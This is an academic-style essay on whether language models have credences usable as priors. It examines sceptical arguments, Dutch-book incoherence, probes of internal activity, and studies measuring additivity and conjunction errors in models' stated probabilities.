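The objection is strongest against models whose choices depend on superficial features of the question. Andrews would count a model as violating the rules if it chose differently when the same bet was described differently. If a model buys a ticket when the offer is called a "bet" but refuses the same terms when it is called an "investment", its choices alone give no reason to prefer one implied credence to the other.

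## The view that neither number is a credence

The views above disagree about how to find a language model's credences, but all allow that it may have some. Sceptics doubt that it has any. If they are right, the difference between a next-token probability and a stated probability is only a difference between two statistics about text, and neither can serve as a prior.

### Are credences the best explanation?

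Keeling and Street's objections to stated probabilities and bridge principles concern measurement, and would matter even if models had credences. They also doubt whether models have credences at all. If no model has credences in the mentalist sense that researchers usually intend, every claim to have measured a model's credence is false, however careful the measurement.

We accept many things that we cannot observe because they best explain what we can observe. Keeling and Street ask whether we should accept that language models have credences for the same reason. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. It may be able to do this because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, or because it has learned statistical patterns in language that are enough to predict the right words. Keeling and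 Street conclude that credences are a possible explanation, but that nobody has yet shown they are the best one.

People who hold this view don't think probe results show that a model has credences. A model's internal activity contains information about whether statements are true, but it could contain that information without the model believing anything. If a model had desires about how the world should be, and those desires happened to correlate with the facts, a probe could find the same information. Even a belief-like state might be all-or-nothing, whereas a credence comes in degrees.

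Some sceptics go further and hold that training on next-word prediction cannot give a model any representation of the world, a challenge that Goldstein and Levinstein address. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein object that this argument infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce.

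Evidence published since Keeling and Street (2024) has made credences a better explanation for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder inferred one hidden degree of belief per case from a model's answers. To test whether the method carried over to new settings, they fitted it on two of their three fields and predicted decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions, even when the instructions also took a new form. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable across settings.

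A sceptic can reply that a model would learn the same orderly pattern from text by people who act on their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. But the reply has become harder to test, because the sceptic now has to name some behaviour that we would expect to differ between a model with credences and one that has only learned patterns.

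### The argument from exploitable predictions

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that a next-word predictor's stated probabilities must be incoherent, because finding the most likely reply to "How likely is this event?" is a different task from working out how likely the event is.

Goldstein's example involves two events that cannot both happen. Suppose they are a home win and an away win in a football match that may also end in a draw. The model spreads its probability over three hypotheses about the chances:

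| Hypothesis | Probability | Home win | Away win | Either team wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. When someone asks about a home win, the model gives "30%" a probability of 0.4 and the other two replies 0.3 each, so greedy decoding produces "30%". For an away win, it produces "40%". But the chance that either team wins is 30% under both hypotheses 2 and 3, so the reply "30%" has a probability of 0.6. The model therefore states 30% for an event that should have 70%, the sum of its first two answers.

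A bookmaker can exploit these replies. For $30, the model buys a ticket that pays $100 if the home team wins, and for $40, one that pays $100 if the away team wins. It then sells the bookmaker, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if either team wins, which leaves it $40 down. If a team wins, the model collects $100 and pays out $100, and if the match is a draw, no ticket pays, so it loses $40 whatever the result.

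The same structure can produce circular preferences. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6. No prior and utility function can explain these choices, so the argument also threatens the behaviourist's way of finding a prior.

A person with the same uncertainty would average over the hypotheses and get 21% for a home win, 25% for an away win and 46% for either. These figures are additive, and an observer who averaged many sampled replies from the model would get the same ones. The incoherence comes from treating one reply as the whole distribution, which gives defenders of stated probabilities a reason to prefer the average reply to the most frequent one.

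The argument depends on two premises. The first is semantic coherence, the assumption that the probabilities of replies to different questions all derive from a single set of probabilities for propositions. The second is that the model is uncertain enough about which reply to give. If the model were less uncertain, with a probability of 0.6 for hypothesis 1, greedy decoding would produce 30%, 40% and 70%, and the bookmaker could not exploit them.

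Goldstein defends the second premise by pointing to how models are trained. Human text contains many different claims about likelihood, so a model that predicts text well will spread its probability over them. Developers also penalise extreme predictions to stop a model from fitting its training text too closely. This is a good case for base models. But post-training often concentrates probability on one reply, as it did with the opening tokens of Gemma4-31B, and *ConfTuner*'s loss is lowest when all the probability is on the right number. A model that was nearly certain to write "21%", "25%" and "46%" would be coherent and would still be predicting tokens. Goldstein considers such a model conceptually possible but contrary to the spirit of next-word prediction. The argument therefore shows that some parts of training push models towards incoherence, but the "never" in the paper's title is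 too strong.

The argument also assumes that each question starts a new conversation. Goldstein grants that within one conversation a powerful model can use its earlier answers of 30% and 40% to state 70% next. A model that reasons before it answers can do something similar in a single reply, by listing the hypotheses and averaging them. But its reasoning can differ between conversations and lead to different numbers, as Smolin and Wilder found. Reasoning can therefore reduce the problem without removing it, although GPT-5's stated probabilities for a claim and its opposite sum to almost exactly one.

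The Dutch book argument doesn't apply to next-token probabilities, since Goldstein assumes that they are coherent. The objection to them is that they don't function as beliefs. A person's beliefs combine with desires to determine how attractive each act is, whereas a model's software picks a token by its probability. But the network could weigh the options in its earlier layers and still pick a probable token at the end, and Goldstein accepts that this is possible in principle. The remaining objection is that the resulting actions would still be incoherent, which again depends on the premise about uncertainty.

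### A statement and its negation

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, offer a proof that language models are logically incoherent. Let μ be the probability a model gives to each string of words, φ a statement and ¬φ its negation. If the model gives any probability to other strings, then

μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) < 1

Coherence requires that credences in a statement and its negation sum to exactly 1. But a model might continue a weather report with "It will rain" with probability 0.30, "It will not rain" with 0.10, and something else with 0.60, so the probabilities of the two statements sum to only 0.40.

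The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on treating the probability of a string as the degree of belief in what the string expresses. The missing 0.60 is the probability that the model writes about something else, such as wind, so it does not show that the model's beliefs about rain are incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about rain and comparing only assent with dissent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids it by defining confidence as the probability, over possible states of the world, that a class of equivalent answers is correct. That definition makes credences coherent by assumption, but it does not show that any model has them.

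Asher and Bhar rely on the same premise to extend the proof to logical truths, such as "It is not the case that it will both rain and not rain". There are infinitely many logical truths, and each should have a probability of 1, but a distribution over strings can give a probability of 1 to only one string.

They also apply the argument to chains of reasoning, which makes it relevant to models that reason before they answer. A valid deduction should have a probability of 1 given the steps before it, but a model gives any particular next step less than that. If each step has a probability of 0.99, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of about 0.37. They conclude that a model will make a logical error if the chain is long enough. But the remaining 0.01 at each step could go to different wordings of the same step or to other valid steps. A model may also notice an error and correct it. The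 inequality holds for every model that spreads its probability over strings, including post-trained ones that reason, but it doesn't show that their credences are incoherent.

### Incoherent people

Even if models are incoherent, they may still have credences. Incoherence rules out credences only on a strict theory, on which an agent must satisfy the axioms of decision theory to have beliefs and desires. Goldstein thinks this theory is probably too strong, because people's preferences may also be circular. Nobody concludes from people's choices about Ellsberg's urn, for instance, that they have no beliefs about the balls. A more plausible theory, which Goldstein traces to the philosopher David Lewis, is that an agent's credences are the most natural ones that approximately fit its betting.

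Goldstein then argues that human and model incoherence are different in kind. We can describe a person as roughly maximizing expected utility, with some noise or a few identifiable biases. A next-word predictor's behavior is better explained by saying that it follows its token probabilities.

Token probabilities can explain any reply once we have computed them, but they give no simple way to predict what a model will do when faced with a new decision. Similarly, a complete record of a person's neurons would account for every action, but we could still usefully explain those actions by the person's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's single hidden number does predict new decisions, at least in strong models, so the explanation based on that number and the one based on token probabilities can both be true.

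Incoherence therefore matters by degree. Goldstein suggests measuring how often models are incoherent and comparing the rate with people's. Smolin and Wilder propose a middle position for weaker models, on which their choices vary systematically with a hidden degree of belief that may not take the form of a probability. Such a model could be more confident of rain than of snow without assigning either a specific probability, such as 0.40. Expected utility theory could not be used to decide whether the model should take an umbrella unless someone first supplied a numerical scale for its confidence.

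### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would make it useful to say that a model has beliefs. They doubt that choices alone can answer this, because a model cannot receive the money it wins in a bet and might not care about it. They therefore look for an internal representation, a state of the network that marks a statement as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and helps determine the output. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

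Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know. True beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. For credences, a proper scoring rule, such as squared distance from the truth, measures accuracy. Coherence means that the representation roughly obeys the probability axioms, covers logical combinations of statements, and stays the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence, since they think people are only coherent enough for talk of beliefs to be useful.

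Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects. Without it, a researcher could not read a model's belief about a new subject where nobody knows the answer. Use means that the model relies on the representation when it decides what to output. In one example, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a rainy day. If researchers alter the model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending the umbrella.

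A model's next-token probabilities and stated probabilities are both outputs, so the standards apply to them only as measurements of some internal state. The table shows what each standard would then require.

| Standard | Token readout | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Yes" gets a large share for known truths, even if text often implies the opposite | Known truths get high numbers and known falsehoods get low ones |
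| Coherence | The shares for a claim and its negation sum to one, and rewording the question changes neither | Numbers from separate conversations add up, and paraphrases get the same number |
| Uniformity | One formula converts the share into a credence for every subject | "80%" expresses the same confidence about medicine as about sport |
| Use | The state behind "yes" also guides choices that don't involve answering yes or no | The state behind the number guides choices when the model hasn't written the number |

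No single standard is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negations. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent and could also be mistaken for one that tracks truth if the test contained only settled facts. The use standard is the best protection against such mistakes, but it is hard to test because nobody knows the overall procedure by which a model turns its beliefs into text.

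### Probabilities read from internal activity

A number that a probe reads from a model's internal activity is a third candidate for the credence. It doesn't depend on the choice between "yes" and its synonyms or on the model's ability to report a figure. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to recover such numbers from Gemma-2-9b-instruct. They wrote 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and paired each with its opposite, in this case the probability of rolling any other number.

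For each question, they took the vector of internal activity at the last token, just before the network computes its logits. They trained a second network to compress this vector into ten numbers and rebuild it from them. They also required that flipping the sign of the first number, z, while keeping the other nine, should produce the vector for the opposite event. They then read z, after rescaling, as the logarithm of the odds:

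P = e^z / (1 + e^z)

A z of 1 gives 0.73 and a z of −1 gives 0.27, and these sum to one. Training used neither the true probabilities nor those the model stated.

They tested the method on 480 new events. The table shows how far, on average, the probabilities for an event and its opposite are from adding up to 1, and the average squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities.

| Source of the probability | Distance from additivity | Squared error |
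|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from internal activity | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | 0.465 |

The recovered numbers were much more coherent than the stated ones and about as accurate. But the method was designed to make opposites sum to one, and rescaling each pair of stated numbers did this at least as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that Gemma has coherent credences it doesn't state, but better evidence that its internal activity carries information about probability, since z tracked the true probabilities without any training on them and had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated ones. The linear probe's failure, despite almost perfect results on its training questions, shows how easily a probe can fit its examples without finding anything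 general.

Zhu and colleagues did not test whether Gemma uses the recovered number. They leave for future work an experiment that changes the number to see whether Gemma's judgements change. But they found that stated probabilities became more accurate and coherent when Gemma considered both events in one prompt and reasoned before answering, as one would expect from Goldstein's point about single conversations.

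Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing use in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter model built to forecast world events, to predict whether its answers would turn out to be right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The two ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well, so the probe's advantage was in calibration. When the model stated 93%, for instance, it was right about 70% of the time.

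The researchers then removed real news articles from the prompts or inserted misleading ones. In 84% of 1,792 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the model's stated forecast. It usually did so even when the written reasoning showed no sign of the change. This suggests that the probe detects something connected to the forecast, but only altering the internal state directly could show that the forecast depends on it.

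Sarfati and colleagues also found that probes could rank the forecasting model's answers at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, about as well as they could afterward. A larger version of the model stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning. The estimate therefore seems to exist before the model writes anything. But they trained the probes on actual outcomes, so a probe may forecast well without measuring the model's beliefs. A probe also estimates only whether the model's own answer is right, whereas a prior must cover every proposition that matters to a choice.

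## Additivity and conjunction errors in stated probabilities

Goldstein's argument implies that the probabilities a model states in separate conversations will conflict. Researchers can check this without knowing how any event turned out, by asking a model about several related events, usually one at a time, and seeing whether the answers obey the probability axioms. Early tests found large errors that resembled human ones. The best current models make much smaller errors, but their size still depends on the question, the model, and irrelevant details of the prompt.

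### Identities that should equal zero

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. They wrote 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. One pair was "rainy" and "cold" on a random day in 2025. For each pair of events, A and B, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, both, either, and each without the other. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first.

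They then combined the answers into probabilistic identities, which are sums that equal zero for every coherent set of credences. The table gives three examples, with the value each would take if a model answered 0.5 to every question.

| Identity | Positive terms minus negative terms | Value if every answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.5 |
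| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 to a rainy day, 0.30 to a cold day without rain, and 0.70 to a day that is rainy or cold. The first two cases are mutually exclusive and together make up the third, so their probabilities should sum to 0.70. They sum to 0.80, so the second identity gives 0.10 instead of 0.

When psychologists ran this test on people, the average was near zero for identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, above zero for those with one extra positive term, and about twice as high for those with two. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

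A systematic pull towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. Most of the events in these identities are fairly improbable, so the pull raises most of the terms, and an identity with more positive than negative terms ends up above zero. Random error around coherent credences would not produce the pattern, because the errors would cancel on average whatever the signs of the terms.

### Estimates from a few imagined cases

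To explain the pull, Zhu and Griffiths borrowed a theory of human judgment from *The Bayesian Sampler*, a 2020 paper by Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater. In this theory, a person estimates a probability by remembering or imagining N cases and counting the number x where the event happens. The simplest estimate would be x/N, but this is unreliable when N is small. For example, someone who remembers only one throw at a target, which hit, would conclude that every throw hits.

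The theory therefore has people combine the count with a general assumption about how often things happen, in the form of a symmetric Beta distribution. The effect is the same as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count:

estimate = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. If the person's credence in the event is θ, then on average Nθ of the cases will include it, and the average estimate is

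(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

The agent's prior, in the decision-theory sense, corresponds to θ. The Beta distribution is also called a prior, but it is a generic assumption applied to every question.

With N = 10 and β = 1, the average estimate is (10θ + 1)/12. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.40 in rain and 0.60 in no rain. Its estimates average 0.417 and 0.583, which still sum to 1 because the pull raises one as much as it lowers the other. Now suppose its credences are 0.40 in rain, 0.10 in snow and 0.50 in a dry day. The estimates average 0.417, 0.167 and 0.500, which sum to 1.083. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a later version of the theory, the average excess for M exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility is

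(M − 2)β / (N + 2β)

which is zero for two outcomes and grows with each further one. Li and colleagues found an excess of this kind in Jev, the decision model at the centre of their paper. When they asked separately about three exclusive labels, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, whereas those for a label and its negation came much closer to 1. With β = 1, about five imagined cases would produce an excess of 0.14.

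To explain conjunction errors, the theory also assumes that people imagine fewer cases for complicated events. If the agent imagined ten cases for every question, a higher credence would always give a higher average estimate, so a conjunction's average estimate could not exceed that of either part. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.10 in snow and 0.08 in snow with wind. Ten imagined cases of snow give an average estimate of (1 + 1)/12, or 0.167. Four imagined cases of snow with wind give (0.32 + 1)/6, or 0.22. The agent commits a conjunction error even though its credences obey the conjunction rule.

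A rival theory by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts replaces the Beta distribution with faulty memory. If people misremember each case with probability d, their average estimate is (1 − 2d)θ + d. With d = 1/12, this equals the sampler's estimate for N = 10 and β = 1. The two theories predict the same averages for all the identities above and differ only on conditional probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler for language models because they think next-word prediction resembles Bayesian inference.

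On either theory, an agent with coherent credences can state incoherent probabilities. This helps the view that models have credences, but not the view that the stated probability is the credence, because the stated number is then a distorted report of θ. Someone who knew N and β could recover θ. A stated 0.22 corresponds to a credence of 0.08 if it came from four imagined cases and 0.164 if it came from ten. Nobody has measured N or β in a language model, and a theory that lets N vary from question to question can fit many patterns of error.

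### Narrower claims, opposites and conjunctions in later models

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) uses 517 claims, written with GPT-4o's help, that nobody can settle for certain. One is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim comes with its negation, a narrower version that entails it, and a broader version that it entails. Under the No Drop rule, a model should never give the narrower version a higher probability than the original claim.

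They tested seven models on 400 of the claims (100 for GPT-4o) and averaged five replies to each question. The table shows how often the models put the claims in the right order, and how often the sum of the probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 100% by a given margin.

| Model | Narrower claim rated lower | Broader claim rated higher | Total off by more than 5 points | Total off by more than 15 points |
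|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 74% | 82% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 77% | 77% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 75% | 85% | 68% |
| Average of all seven | 58% | 72% | 86% | 64% |

The ordering results look worse than they are because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as errors, reasoning that the broader claim always covers some further possibility. A model that prefers round figures will often give two similar claims the same number, which is imprecise but not an incoherent ranking. The totals do not have this problem, but they are poor. In nearly half of GPT-4o's pairs, the two probabilities summed to more than 15 points above or below 100%. The sampler predicts that such pairs sum to 1 on average, but Freedman and Toni measured the size of the misses, not their direction, so their figures cannot test this prediction.

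Telling the models to think step by step made little difference. For the two GPT models, Freedman and Toni also averaged the five most probable number tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In one example, "95" had a probability of 0.803 and "90" had 0.179, and the average was 94. With this averaging, GPT-4o rated the narrower claim lower in 76% of pairs. The share of its totals off by more than 5 points fell to 75%, but the share off by more than 15 points rose to 52%.

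A year later, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found far fewer errors. They used data from a study in which Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various combinations of states. They ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 of the participants, giving it that person's age, sex, education and home state and asking it the same 78 questions.

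| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunctions rated below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap between 1 and the total for the two candidates in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

GPT-5's near-perfect totals are less impressive than they seem, because each run could see its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states and candidates came first, so GPT-5 could see its figure for Biden in Ohio when it gave one for Trump. Goldstein expects a model to be coherent in this situation. The questions about combinations are a better test of whether separate judgments agree, because they came later, when most of the single-state answers had dropped out of view.

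The conjunction errors were also small. People rated the conjunction above both of its parts in about 37% of their errors, while GPT-5 did so in 0.5% of its errors. Imannezhad and colleagues counted any excess over the less likely event's probability as an error, and slight excesses are easy to produce when one event nearly guarantees another. If Trump has a 95% chance in Missouri and a 35% chance in Michigan, and would almost certainly win Missouri if he won Michigan, the probability that he wins both is just under 35%, so an answer of 36% counts as an error.

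In runs where GPT-5 made more conjunction errors, it also made more disjunction errors. The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that one mechanism causes both kinds of error in GPT-5. It could be simple arithmetic. If a model's answers satisfy the first identity in the table above, then

P(A and B) − P(B) = P(A) − P(A or B)

so every conjunction error comes with a disjunction error of the same size. With 95% for Missouri, 35% for Michigan and 36% for both, the identity requires 94% for either, which is below the figure for Missouri. GPT-5's two kinds of error might therefore reflect a system that keeps its answers consistent in one respect while getting the overlap slightly wrong.

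GPT-5 may have known who won in 2020, so the researchers reran 100 of the profiles with the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. Its conjunction error rate was even lower, at 12.9%.

Other recent models rarely fail plain conjunction tests. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports no English-language conjunction errors for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 10% for Mistral Large. But the same models did much worse on a less famous requirement, that a probability should move in one direction as the dose of a cause increases. Each of the five violated it in 28% to 33% of cases. The conjunction error appears in many textbooks, so a model may have learned to avoid it without having coherent probabilities in general.

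### Measuring incoherence as a guaranteed profit

Each of these tests checks one rule at a time. Andrews and Sarkar use a measure that covers every rule connecting a list of events. It is based on de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. They imagine a trader who treats the model's probabilities as prices and looks for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. If that profit is zero, the probabilities are coherent.

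Suppose the list has n events. A ticket on event i costs the stated probability p_i and pays 1 if the event happens. The trader buys b_i tickets on it, or sells them if b_i is negative. M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The guaranteed profit is

max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The sum is the trader's profit if outcome j occurs. The trader chooses the bets that maximize the smallest profit across outcomes, and the limit on total stakes keeps that profit finite. This is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

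In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return the next day would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the range above, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two should sum to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 lower. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range collects a net 0.0111 at the start, and the payouts cancel whatever the stock does.

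The profit is also the smallest margin such that changing each probability by no more than that margin can make the set coherent. In the example, raising the first two numbers by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, and the first two now add up to the third, apart from rounding. The football replies in Goldstein's argument, 30%, 40% and 30%, would give a guaranteed profit of 0.133.

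Andrews and Sarkar showed models 60 days of a stock's returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one. They tested 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs and asked each question in a new session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

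GPT-OSS-120B's answers needed corrections of about a fifth of a percentage point on average, and Mistral's needed about 20 points. A model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would give the trader a profit of 0.25, so Mistral's answers were not much more coherent than answering 0.5 every time. GPT-OSS-120B's errors were small but too large to come from rounding, because the researchers asked for four decimal places, and rounding at that level could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

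The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* found a positive relationship in people too. The sampler would explain this relationship, because an agent that imagines more cases becomes both more accurate and more coherent.

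Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks moving together, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024, more than the entire profit on the basic questions. A longer list can't lower this profit, because the trader has more bets to choose from, so they also compared lists of equal length. Lists with tighter logical links still gave larger profits. A prior for real decisions has to cover far more connected propositions than 14 ranges of one stock's return, so the profit on the basic questions probably understates the problem.

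### Remarks about coffee and phone batteries

The wording around the question changed GPT-OSS-120B's score even when the events stayed the same. Andrews and Sarkar inserted short notes from the person asking. In different notes, the person said they had drunk coffee that morning, had a phone battery at 70%, felt afraid or optimistic about the stock, or had 10% of their savings in the company. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent. Incoherence increased most with the optimistic note and with one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but gave a gut feeling of "around 70%". Irrelevant remarks could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

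A small pull towards a number in the prompt is enough to make a model's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to more than 1. Suppose a model has probabilities of 0.40 for an event and 0.60 for its opposite, and each answer moves a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04. A trader who sells half a ticket on each at these prices makes a guaranteed 0.02, which is ten times the basic score.

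Even if a person's optimism is weak evidence about the stock, it cannot make both a rise and a fall more likely, because evidence should move an agent from one coherent set of credences to another. A mention of coffee, like a change of response scale, can change the number a model states, so a single stated probability is a poor guide to the model's prior.

Relevant information did not always help. Adding the company's name raised the guaranteed profit a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered it, but an instruction to count those frequencies and adjust them raised it sharply.

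### Is the incoherence noise?

If each answer were a coherent credence plus random error, averaging many answers would remove the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times. In 95% of cases, all five answers were identical, even at a temperature of 1. Averaging the five made the answers only slightly more coherent, and Andrews and Sarkar conclude that randomness does not seem to be the main cause of the incoherence.

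This is strong evidence that GPT-OSS-120B does not produce its answers the way the sampler does. If it imagined new cases each time, with N = 10, β = 1 and a credence of 0.5, its answers would have a standard deviation of 0.13, and five in a row would match less than once in 500 attempts. Zhu and Griffiths found variation closer to the sampler's in the older models, whose repeated answers varied most when their average was near 0.5, as the theory predicts. GPT-OSS-120B could instead apply the pull towards 0.5 directly, without imagining any cases. But then the separate ranges in the stock example should have summed to more than the combined range, and they summed to less.

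The 95% figure does not rule out occasional random slips. If one question in 20 gets a varying answer, and these questions are spread at random, about half of all sets of 14 will contain at least one (1 − 0.95^14 = 0.51). That is close to the 48 of 100 stock-days on which the trader could make at least 0.1%. Averaging would not help much with rare slips. If one answer in five contains a slip, the trader profits in one round of five, and averaging the answers spreads the same profit over all five rounds.

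The stock example also suggests that the errors might come from miscounting. The three probabilities, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, are 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths, and the prompt listed 60 past returns. The model seems to have counted the returns in each range and reported the fractions, but 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49, so it must have miscounted somewhere. This would explain why its answers became more coherent when it was given a table of frequencies and less coherent when it was told to count. Errors of this kind are more like clerical mistakes than signs of conflicting beliefs.

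Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates random from lasting incoherence in seven newer models. The test uses the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each possible state of the world, weighted by how likely each state is:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z)

In one problem, several newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that one of them, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asks for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compares the model's direct answer with the figure its other answers imply.

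The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), on which a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If a model's gap for a problem is +0.3 in one wording, −0.3 in another and 0 in the third, the incoherence is noise from the wording. If the gap stays near +0.3 in all three, the judgments really conflict. The table reports the incoherence that persists across wordings, calculated by averaging each problem's gap over its wordings, squaring the result, averaging the squares over problems, subtracting a third of the variance between wordings, and taking the square root.

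| Model | Average gap | Noise from wording | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* |

An asterisk marks a lasting gap that is statistically distinguishable from zero. The lasting gap can exceed the average gap because squaring gives more weight to a few large errors.

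The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Noise explains most of the incoherence in some models and much less of it in others. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from the wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's gap but not Gemini's.

The lasting gaps also differ in direction between models. On problems about claims with several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, which is consistent with overrating conjunctions, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Most of the lasting incoherence was specific to particular problems, so no fixed correction would remove it. A pull towards 0.5 shared by all language models can't explain these patterns, and Potash suggests that the failures come from each model's training.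 Potash used only 83 comparisons to separate noise from lasting gaps, and the uncertainty for individual models is large.

The models did well on problems that stated every number in a simple form, where the average gap never exceeded 0.055. The large gaps appeared when the models had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers or combine several linked claims, as most decisions require.

### Asking about all the events at once

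Andrews and Sarkar nearly eliminated the incoherence by asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single prompt. The guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding alone would leave. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. Pairing events without a strong logical connection made the answers less coherent, so the improvement came from the connections rather than the longer prompt.

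This result is also hard to reconcile with the sampler. An agent that used the same imagined cases for all its answers would still be incoherent, because it would add β to every count. With β = 1, after a single throw that hit the coconut and knocked it off, it would give 2/3 to a hit, 2/3 to a hit that knocks the coconut off, and 1/3 to a hit that doesn't. The last two should sum to 2/3, but they sum to 1. GPT-OSS-120B evidently uses a better method when it can see all the events together, such as fixing the probabilities of the four ranges and adding them up.

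Reasoning longer about a single question doesn't have the same effect. The two most coherent models Potash tested used the fewest reasoning tokens, about 400 and 500 per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used almost 17,000. When the same model reasoned longer about one wording of a problem than about another, its answers were no more coherent.

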